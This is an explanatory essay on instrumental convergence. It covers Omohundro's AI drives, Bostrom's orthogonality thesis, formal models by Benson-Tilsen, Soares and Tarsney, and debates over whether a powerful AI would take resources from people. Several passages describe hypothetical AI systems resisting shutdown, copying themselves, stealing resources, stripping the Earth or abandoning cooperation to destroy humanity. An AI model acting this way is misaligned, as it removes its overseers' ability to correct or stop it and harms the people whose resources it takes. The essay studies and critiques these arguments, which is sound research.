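# Instrumental convergence as an argument: limited resources, their value across goals, and competing agents

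## The argument and its three questions

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For example, someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to found a school both have reason to get money. The claim is mainly used in the study of artificial intelligence. If it is true, a machine with a harmless-sounding purpose could still have reason to gather energy and matter that people need, and to stop them from switching it off.

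The best-known of these shared goals is getting more resources. A resource is anything an agent can use up or control to make the outcomes it wants more likely, such as energy, matter, money or computing power. The case for expecting agents to seek resources depends on three questions. Are the resources an agent can use limited? Would more of them help with most goals? Do other agents want, hold or guard the same resources?

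### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Economists use a utility function to assign each outcome a number that measures how much the agent values it. A delivery robot's utility function might count the parcels delivered, so that delivering ten parcels has a utility of 10.

Agents rarely know for certain what their actions will lead to. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the robot can take a fast road, with a 90% chance of delivering all ten parcels and a 10% chance of delivering none, or a slow road, where it is certain to deliver exactly eight. The fast road has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the slow road has 8, so a robot that maximises expected utility takes the fast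 one.

A Markov decision process extends this to a series of choices. It is a model in which an agent moves between states by its actions and collects rewards on the way. Take a cleaning robot with two states, charged and flat. Cleaning earns a reward of 1 and runs the battery flat; docking earns nothing and fills the battery again. Over ten steps from a full battery, a robot that alternates between cleaning and docking collects 5, and a robot that never docks collects 1. Now replace the reward for cleaning with a reward for sorting mail. The sums stay the same, and the best plan still includes docking at every second step, although docking earns nothing in either version. (Researchers have used the same kind of model to prove formal results about power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.)

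The robot doesn't have to like docking to do it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about making AI systems safe, compares this to air travel. Passengers on a plane all have tickets because they wanted to get somewhere and expected a ticket to get them there, not because they enjoy buying tickets.

### What each question contributes

Suppose an agent has 10 units of energy and a goal that takes energy to achieve. It can put all 10 towards the goal immediately, or it can use 2 to fetch 5 more, which leaves it with 13.

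This is a real choice because the agent's resources are limited. With only 10 units, whatever it uses for one thing can't be used for anything else, so a trip that brings back more units than it uses is worth making. An agent with an endless supply would gain nothing by fetching 5 more.

Because energy is useful for many goals, an observer can predict the trip without knowing what the agent wants. Whether the agent makes one paperclip or one small diamond per unit of energy, the trip raises its output from 10 to 13. Arbital makes the reverse inference, that a traveller who found superconducting cables strung across a distant planet could guess that some intelligence had put them there, without knowing what it was making, because efficient energy transport is useful for so many purposes. An agent whose goal takes only 6 units, however, already has enough without the trip. The main dispute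 under the second question is how many goals are like this.

So far, the argument doesn't imply that anyone ends up worse off, since the 5 units of energy might come from sunlight on an empty roof. But energy is rivalrous, meaning that when one agent has it, less is left for others. If the 5 units come from another agent's battery, that agent ends up with 5 fewer. Getting more energy can therefore lead to conflict when there are other agents.

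Other agents can also make a resource not worth pursuing by guarding it, for example by locking the battery away. If the trip succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed trip leaves the agent with the 8 units it did not spend, the expected result is 8 + 5*p* units. The trip is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.4, because the agent has 10 units if it stays. If a lock cuts the chance of success to 30%, both the paperclip machine and the diamond machine do better to leave the battery alone.

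The three questions also help to sort the objections. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which recasts the argument as a mathematical model, collects several of them. Frank Tipler thinks that powerful agents would have no reason to bother people because there is more than enough for everyone, so he disagrees about whether resources are limited. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall expect highly capable machines to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are beneficial, so they disagree about what other agents add to the argument. Someone persuaded by Tipler does not need Hall's argument, and refuting one does not refute the other.

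### The argument as premises and conclusions

Written out, the argument has four premises, an intermediate conclusion and a final one.

1. An agent has fewer resources than it could use.
2. For most final goals, an agent with more resources could achieve its goal to a higher degree, or with a higher probability.
3. The agent chooses its actions by their expected results. *(Short versions of the argument usually leave this premise unstated.)*
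4. So, for most final goals, the agent will gather more resources whenever it expects this to serve its goal better than anything else it could do.
5. Other agents want, hold or guard many of the same resources.
6. So, for most final goals, the agent has reason to compete with other agents for resources, or to take them, unless trade or restraint would serve its goal better.

Both conclusions have an exception, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on how often it applies. For instance, an agent that cares about the battery's owner may serve its own goal best by leaving the battery where it is.

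The premise about expected results is easy to overlook, because writers tend to build it into their definitions. Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist who first made the general argument, begins *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, by describing an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Similarly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Such definitions make it easy to move from "more energy would help" to "the system will go after more energy" without noticing the premise in between. But a system that follows a fixed routine or imitates examples could fail to go after energy that would help it.

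Omohundro gives a reason to expect the premise to hold. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive between the three cities indefinitely, using up time and fuel without ever ending up anywhere you like better. Rivals can exploit such preferences by offering a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. The expected utility theorem, which began with John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, generalises the point. In Omohundro's summary, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources for nothing. Omohundro infers that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such weaknesses wherever doing so took few enough resources.

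Bostrom is more cautious about this kind of reasoning. An agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses money only if it meets someone clever enough to exploit them and agrees to bet. If it expects no such encounter, or has a policy of not betting, it loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of fixing them. That seems right, and it weakens the case for expecting perfect maximisers. However, the argument does not require perfect maximisers, since the agent in the energy example only needs to notice that 13 is more than 10 and act on it.

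### Minsky, Omohundro and Bostrom

In the most famous early example, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, imagined a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares retell it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, the machine might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. It would do this to get building materials, without any hostility toward the Earth's inhabitants.

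The Riemann hypothesis is no longer open. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered it "working with Claude", the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof did not require the whole planet's resources, so Minsky's example fails as a forecast about this theorem, but its reasoning still applies to any open problem that might need more computing power than the machine has.

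Minsky gave a single example, but Omohundro (2007) made a general argument about sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008. By "drives" Omohundro means tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The paper lists, in order, a system's drives to understand and improve itself, protect its utility function, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

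In the talk, Omohundro applied this argument to a chess robot, chosen because it sounds innocent. A robot that has been turned off can't play chess, so being turned off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own values, and it will resist. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. These predictions apply to a powerful planner that cares only about chess, not to an ordinary chess program, which considers only chess moves.

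Most of the premises already appear in Omohundro's work. In a passage that Arbital quotes from his 2008 paper, he observes that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy, and continues, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." In his talk, he brings other agents into the argument, remarking that a system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting what it needs.

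Bostrom gave the idea its present name and its standard definition. An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such values. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. No one has a drive to file a tax return, but doing so is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

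The definition combines two claims, one about what would be useful and one about what agents are likely to do. Critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, dispute the link between them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the appeal to convergence in leading arguments that AI systems will seek power.

Bostrom goes further than Omohundro by pointing out that humans are physical resources, and possibly threats, to a machine indifferent to them. But he is also more cautious about other agents, warning that rivals with similar powers complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. For example, an agent that starts late may find that others have already secured everything within reach. The three questions reorganize these premises from Omohundro and Bostrom so that the part about rivals can be examined separately.

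### The orthogonality thesis

Writers usually pair instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which comes from the same paper by Bostrom. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal. For example, a very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating more digits of pi.

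Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent and still pursue a pointless or immoral goal, because he uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill in finding means to ends. This is his reply to the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that such a goal is pointless, or would come to understand what is morally right and be moved by it. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. This may well be irrational, but the man can still plan very well for the other days of the week. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

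Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The argument needs both theses. If convergence held but all highly intelligent agents came to care about people, they would still gather resources, but they would spend them on things that people have reason to welcome. If strange goals were possible but convergence failed, the sand-counter might stay on its beach and bother no one. If both theses hold, a highly capable agent can have no concern for people and a use for what they depend on. Bostrom's example is a machine that calculates pi and cooperates with humanity for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, it would stop cooperating at once.

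If intelligence does not determine an agent's goals, an observer cannot infer a machine's goals from the fact that it is intelligent. Bostrom sees three other ways to predict its behaviour. An observer could know which goal the designers successfully built in or, if the machine was copied from a human brain, know the human. The third way, reasoning from convergent instrumental goals, requires neither kind of knowledge. Bostrom thinks it becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them.

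Arbital adds that the usual list of convergent goals covers most of what an agent needs to survive and grow. An agent with a bizarre final goal would therefore not need a separate desire for survival to last, so its goal need not be a handicap.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not say how likely engineers are to build a machine that counts sand, makes paperclips or cares about people.

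## Are an agent's resources limited?

The argument's first premise is that an agent has fewer resources than it could use. People who argue about this premise often misunderstand each other because "limited" has three meanings.

Firewood for heating a cabin can be limited in three ways. The total is finite, because the forest has only so many trees. The wood is scarce relative to the owner's uses if one more log would warm a cold room. It is also slow to obtain, because each log takes ten minutes to chop. These limits don't always occur together. An owner with a full shed in April has no use for another log, even if only a few trees remain, and because chopping is slow, the owner can still run short in January even if the forest is endless.

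Every agent's total resources are finite. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the long-run constraints on a superintelligence as the available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. The nearby supply of matter is much smaller. According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. Computing power is also finite, because the maximum number of calculations a computer can make per second is proportional to its energy.

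A resource can be finite without an agent having any reason to acquire more of it. The galaxy contains a finite amount of hydrogen, for example, but a delivery robot has no reason to collect any. The reason to acquire a resource depends on its marginal value, which is how much one more unit helps achieve a goal. The premise requires only that one more unit help at all. For the agent to acquire that unit, the benefit must also exceed what the agent gives up to get it.

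### Bounded and open-ended goals

A bounded goal is one that an agent can fully achieve, such as fetching one cup of coffee. An open-ended goal is one that the agent can always make more progress on, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

Suppose a robot has to deliver one cup of coffee, and each attempt uses one unit of energy and works half the time. With *r* units, every attempt fails with probability 0.5^*r*, so the robot succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^*r*. A second machine makes one paperclip per unit of energy.

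| Units of energy | Chance of coffee | Added by the next unit | Paperclips | Added by the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 percentage points | 1 | 1 paperclip |
| 5 | 96.9% | 1.6 percentage points | 5 | 1 paperclip |
| 10 | 99.90% | 0.05 percentage points | 10 | 1 paperclip |

More energy always raises the coffee robot's chance of success, but each unit adds half as much as the one before. The eleventh unit adds about 0.05 percentage points, so the robot takes it only if getting it lowers the chance by less than that. If the delay from fetching each unit lowers the chance by 0.1 points, the robot stops at nine units, because the tenth would add just under 0.1. If the delay lowers the chance by only a thousandth as much, the robot stops at nineteen.

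The paperclip machine has no such stopping point. The millionth unit of a resource adds as much to its goal as the first, so if one unit is worth the effort of getting it, so is every other unit that takes the same effort.

Some open-ended goals lie in between. Suppose a machine values *r* paperclips at the logarithm of *r*, so that the next paperclip adds roughly 1/*r*. If getting the resources for each paperclip subtracts 0.001 from that value, the machine stops at about a thousand paperclips. If it subtracts a thousandth as much, the machine stops at about a million. Another paperclip would always add some value, but how many resources the machine takes depends heavily on the size of the loss.

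### When the coffee has arrived

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook thread in which several AI researchers argued about a coffee robot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had said that a machine with any goal has a reason to preserve itself, since a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, so you can then turn it off.

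LeCun is right about a robot whose goal ends with the delivery. If nothing after the delivery affects its utility, the robot then gains nothing from more energy or from staying switched on. His remark doesn't cover the time before the delivery, when being switched off would still prevent it from delivering the coffee.

One reply is that the robot can never be completely certain of success. The cup might contain tea, or a sensor might be faulty. A robot that is 99.9% sure could use more energy to check the cup and, if necessary, bring another. This reply works if the robot's utility depends on whether someone really got coffee, because some doubt remains and more energy therefore has some marginal value. It fails if utility depends only on what a sensor shows at noon, since nothing the robot does after noon can change that.

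The reply is stronger than it looks, because a robot that cares only about coffee has no other use for energy. It would use a city's electricity to gain an extra 0.05 percentage points, unless doing so made the coffee less likely in some other way. But large projects usually carry such risks. If seizing a power station brings a 1% chance that someone stops the robot before it delivers, that lowers its chance of success by about twenty times as much as the eleventh unit would raise it.

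An agent that would gain something from one more unit of a resource will not necessarily take it, let alone every unit after it. People often make the mistake of inferring from a positive marginal value that an agent wants unlimited resources. Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about degrees of power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Most people sometimes pursue money, many fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. Even a sound argument that machines will seek power would leave open whether they will seek enough to disempower everyone else.

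Designers could try to make an agent stop earlier by having it "satisfice", which means carrying out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, suggested this in 1956. With a threshold of 99%, the coffee robot could choose a plan that takes seven units, but it could also choose one that takes seven million, because the threshold excludes only plans that achieve too little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a satisficer could pass its threshold by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal, and the second agent might not be easily satisfied.

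LeCun also argued that nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell replied that this proved the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them to some extent, because Facebook did deploy an open-ended objective but was also able to replace it.

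Goals can also be limited in time. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that a system without long-term goals has less reason to gain control of as many resources as possible. For example, a robot whose only goal is to make coffee this morning gains nothing from a solar farm that would start producing power next year.

### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares designed their model partly to answer Tipler's objection that there is more than enough for everyone.

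In the model, the universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent allocates resources to the regions and picks one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and the agent keeps whatever it did not allocate. The agent gives a number to each region's final state and adds up the numbers. It chooses a plan with the highest total among those it can carry out. If it gives the same number to every possible state of a region, it is indifferent to that region.

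Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns it later. The definition requires every step to return the resources it uses, so the panels qualify only if building them and returning the energy count as one step.

They prove three theorems:

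1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs no resources that one of the agent's best plans uses elsewhere. Then at least one of its best plans draws resources from the region.
2. Suppose those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. Then all of its best plans draw resources from the region.
3. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

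The proof of the second theorem starts with any plan that draws nothing from the region. The region adds the same number to the total whatever the agent does there, so a plan that uses the region's resources to do better elsewhere has a higher total. The original plan was therefore not one of the best.

The theorems show only that the agent takes something from the region. To show how it might take nearly everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

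Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent is indifferent to region *h*, and the region it cares about contains four 0s. If it leaves *h* alone, it has to burn two of those 0s to turn the other two into 1s, for a total of 2. The agent instead burns all four bits in *h*, because it can then turn all four 0s into 1s, for a total of 4.

Now suppose that the other region starts with three 1s and a single 0. The agent needs only one unit of energy, and the other three bits in *h* are worth nothing to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rule this case out by assuming that there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as bits in *h*, which means that energy is scarce relative to the agent's uses for it. Because the Bit Universe assumes scarcity in order to show what follows from it, it can't establish that a real agent's resources are scarce.

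It also shows that an agent can interfere with a region it cares about. An agent that likes 1s in *h* will turn as many bits there as it can into 1s and burn most of the rest. If people live in *h* and want a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they will probably lose that pattern.

In this model, the agent has a reason to leave a region untouched if at least one of the following is true:

- Getting resources out of the region would use up at least as much as it yields.
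- More resources would not improve anything the agent cares about elsewhere.
- The agent values the region as it is by more than it could gain elsewhere.

If none of them quite holds but the agent would gain nothing overall, it may take the resources or leave them.

The size of the rest of the universe could matter only indirectly, by giving the agent so much that more would be useless, and this would have to be shown for the goal in question. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that Tipler would need to argue that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields, which they find implausible. An average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living matter hold about 100 million joules of chemical energy. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same point less formally. An indifferent machine can harvest both the Sun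 and the living things on Earth.

### How much the model proves

The conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit would require it to be more or less omniscient. It also assumes that the agent's actions in one region affect other regions only through its resources, and that extra resources never hinder it. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model represents the agent's destruction only crudely. Other agents appear only as predictable features of a region.

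Thorstad's more basic complaint is that the theorems about indifference are unsurprising. Thorstad cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning, and thinks no theorem was needed to show that a powerful agent with no concern for people might treat them badly too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares largely agree, writing that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Their model is still useful against Tipler, who did not find the argument obvious.

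Thorstad's objections to the third theorem are more damaging. The agent's concern for each region is an input to the model, and nothing in the model implies that designers would set it low for the region where people live. If they set it high, the agent would move resources into that region rather than out of it. In the first Bit Universe example, drawing on *h* raises the total elsewhere from 2 to 4. If the agent also had some concern for *h*, the theorem would imply that it draws on *h* when the state of *h* could change its utility by at most 1, but would imply nothing when the state of *h* could change its utility by 3. Designers might also put an upper limit on the agent's utility, which would rule out large gains elsewhere, so a moderate concern for people could outweigh the gains that remain.

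I think the objection about limits succeeds, but a high weight would protect people only if it were attached to something they want. The example of the agent that fills *h* with 1s shows this.

### The sunlight essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the argument from abundance in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). People making this argument claimed that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large.

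Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole that let through about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. It would then have slightly less energy for its goals, and it would get nothing in return unless it cared about something on Earth. The small size of the loss would not give it a reason to leave the hole. Similarly, Bernard Arnault, a billionaire with $170 billion at the time, won't give you $77, although that is about the same share of his fortune.

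If the machine did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky concludes that the argument depends almost entirely on whether the machine cares, and very little on how abundant resources are.

This argument is convincing for a machine like the paperclip maker, which can use every unit of a resource. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it doesn't apply to a machine whose goals require only a few gigawatts. One answer is that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one would regard it as a failure and build another. Yudkowsky's more technical answer is that training may produce a utility function with a hundred uncontrolled pieces. If even one piece is open-ended, the machine can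 always do slightly better by using a little more energy.

In the LessWrong replies to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one commenter pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected some generosity would have been right. Another noted that Arnault turns down requests for $77 partly because so many people could make them. Giving everyone alive $77 would cost over $600 billion, but a superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. Defenders of the essay answered that Arnault chooses which causes to support, and that a superintelligence would also have countless other uses for the energy, including other candidates for charity.

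The most important reply predates the essay. Commenting on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh a gain that small. Christiano expects minds to have messy preferences, and sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

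Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem supports the same conclusion. It applies only when the gain elsewhere is larger than the agent's concern for the region, so the smaller the gain, the less concern is needed to keep the theorem from applying. Yudkowsky's hundred pieces could support either side, since one of them might be open-ended and another might be a mild liking for people.

Soares replied that the post was only about completely indifferent machines, and that getting an AI to care even a little in the right way is almost as hard as getting it to fully share human values. A machine that cares about "something like humans" might prefer improved imitations to actual humans. This is a serious worry, but it is about what the machine values rather than whether its resources are limited.

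Sparing people might also take a much larger share of an AI's resources than these estimates suggest. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a massive industrial race between AIs that fail to coordinate, in which any AI that kept humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. An impatient AI might also object to the delay caused by keeping the Earth habitable. Christiano thinks this would probably slow an AI's expansion by about a month, which is trivial over billions of years but could decide a war between rivals.

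## Do more resources help with most goals?

The argument's second premise is that more resources would help with most final goals. More resources would help the coffee robot and the paperclip maker, but two examples aren't enough to establish a claim about most goals, and nobody can check infinitely many. Defenders of the premise therefore try to explain why resources would be useful to an agent whatever it wanted.

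### All-purpose means

The idea is older than the study of AI safety. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the political philosopher Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know whether they will be rich or talented, or even what they want out of life. Their aims may turn out to be as opposed as those of rival religions, but they still have to work out which rules would be good for them.

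They can do this because some things are worth having on almost any plan of life. Rawls calls these "primary goods". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists them as rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. By "powers" Rawls means the authority that comes with an office, such as a judge's, rather than a general ability to bring about outcomes. Income and wealth are "all-purpose means" because people can exchange them for many other things. Someone who doesn't know whether she will become a missionary or a mountaineer can therefore prefer more money to less.

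An observer trying to predict an unfamiliar machine faces much the same problem as a person behind the veil of ignorance. But Rawls could assume that people have roughly similar needs, live alongside each other, and do better by cooperating than by living alone. These assumptions may not hold for a machine that counts sand, so it may have no use for some of the goods Rawls thought everyone would want, such as self-respect.

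In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin points out that earlier writers used similar reasoning to reach comforting conclusions. Immanuel Kant, on one common reading, argued that everyone has a reason to want a world in which people sometimes help each other, because anyone might need help, whatever their goals. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to reach an alarming conclusion, and he needs it to work for minds with goals that no human has ever had.

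Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital, treats the real world as an extremely complicated game. At the start, a highly capable player has to choose between two moves, "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". Yudkowsky thinks anyone can make a good guess about which it will choose, even though a much better player's exact moves are usually impossible to predict. Choosing never to gather more resources rules out every plan that needs more than the player already has. To prefer that move, the player would have to expect one of the few remaining plans to beat all the others. Suppose a paperclip maker could produce 10^55 paperclips by using most of the stars within reach. It would be very surprising if it could produce more by using none of them.

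The example works because the two moves are general. Arbital warns that a strategy isn't convergent merely because it is better than doing nothing. You could get to San Francisco by paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket, but you won't if someone else is selling one for $400. Similarly, mining resources with pickaxes would help with many goals, but there is probably a better way to achieve nearly all of them. The game therefore supports the claim that most agents have reason to gather some resources in some way. It is much less helpful when an agent has to choose between two plans that each provide some resources and rule out others.

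It also leaves open what "most goals" means. Arbital suggests counting computer programs, between 20 and 1,000 bits long, that assign a utility to each outcome. A strategy would count as convergent if it seemed preferable under at least 90% of these programs. This makes the claim more definite, but whether a strategy reaches 90% is a matter of intuition, since nobody has gone through the programs.

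### Goals drawn at random

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) replaces the intuition with proofs. Earlier theorems relied on strong assumptions about the agent or its surroundings. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares divided the universe into regions, and Alexander Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent collects rewards as it moves between states. Tarsney needs only a decision tree, a diagram of the choices an agent might face.

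The agent chooses which way to go at some forks in the tree, and at the others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies the agent's choice at each fork where it has one. Each strategy gives every outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. An agent at any point in the tree therefore has a set of lotteries to choose from, and it picks the one with the highest expected utility. If it has to choose between two positions, it goes to the one whose best lottery has the higher expected utility.

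Sharadin, a critic of the argument, argues that defenders of convergence must explain what it means for something to "promote" a goal. In Tarsney's framework, one position serves a goal better than another if its best lottery has a higher expected utility.

To represent ignorance of what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, giving each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The draw has to meet three conditions:

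- It favours no outcome. If two outcomes swap utilities, the resulting goal is exactly as likely as the original.
- It excludes no goal. Every range of utilities has some chance of coming up, however small.
- It almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. The probability that all outcomes get the same utility is zero.

Suppose someone ranks positions by how much power they give, and an agent must choose between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one. The ranking is weakly convergent if an agent with a randomly drawn goal is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every draw that meets the three conditions. An agent that finds the two positions equally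 good picks one at random.

All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney admits that this is a substantive assumption, and is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave this way. But it concerns only how the agent pursues its goal, whatever that goal is.

### A poor agent and a rich one

Suppose a person's life can turn out in three ways: she sails round the world (A), founds a school (B), or enters a monastery (C). If she is poor, she can give any one of these outcomes a probability of 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for each of the others. If she is rich, she can raise that to 0.8, which leaves 0.1 for each.

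Suppose her utility is 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. She aims for A whether she is poor or rich. If she is poor, her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.60. If she is rich, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.84.

Being rich moves 0.15 of probability from each of the other outcomes to her favourite. This raises her expected utility whatever her favourite is, unless she values all three outcomes equally. An observer who knows nothing about her goals can therefore predict that she would rather be rich.

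Suppose an attempt to get rich fails with probability *p*, and failure always leads to C, her worst outcome. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × 0.84 is more than 0.60, so she will try as long as the chance of failure is below about 29%.

### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. One range can be wider than another in several senses, and Tarsney proves a different result for each.

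| Relation | Position X gives more power than position Y if ... | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | X includes all of Y's lotteries, and others too, once some outcomes in Y have swapped places | Weak (Proposition 3) |
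| Permuted interiority | X extends Y's range in every direction, once some outcomes in Y have swapped places | Strict (Proposition 4) |

Each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle with a corner for each of the three outcomes. The more probable an outcome is, the closer the point is to its corner. The poor agent can aim for one outcome or toss a coin to decide which to aim for, so her lotteries fill a small triangle in the middle. The rich agent's lotteries fill a larger triangle that contains the smaller one, and their edges don't touch.

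This is an example of interiority. To prove Proposition 2, Tarsney starts with the best lottery in the smaller set. Because the larger set extends beyond that lottery in every direction, an agent with the larger set can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and get higher expected utility than anything in the smaller set provides. The only exception is an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and such agents have probability zero.

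**Inclusion** is less demanding, because the larger set may extend the smaller one in only some directions. Suppose a poor agent finds a sponsor who supports only sailors. She can now give A a probability of 0.8, and her other options stay as they were. If she cares only about entering the monastery, the sponsor makes no difference to her, so convergence isn't absolute here.

The larger set's advantage is still strict. An agent with the larger set can always use the best lottery from the smaller one, so it never does worse. For any lottery that only the larger set contains, some goal makes that lottery better than everything in the smaller set. In the picture, you can always draw a straight line between a shape without dents and a point outside it, and the direction of the line gives the utilities for such a goal. Slightly different utilities would give the same result, so a random draw has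 some chance of producing a goal like this. Agents with such goals choose the larger set, and no agent has a reason to choose the smaller one.

Neither relation can compare an agent that has a lot of control over who sails with one that has a little control over who founds a school. **Permuted inclusion** allows such comparisons by ignoring which outcomes an agent controls. The proof of weak convergence relies on the draw favouring no outcome. If two sets differ only by a swap of outcomes, an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Adding lotteries to either set can't make it worse.

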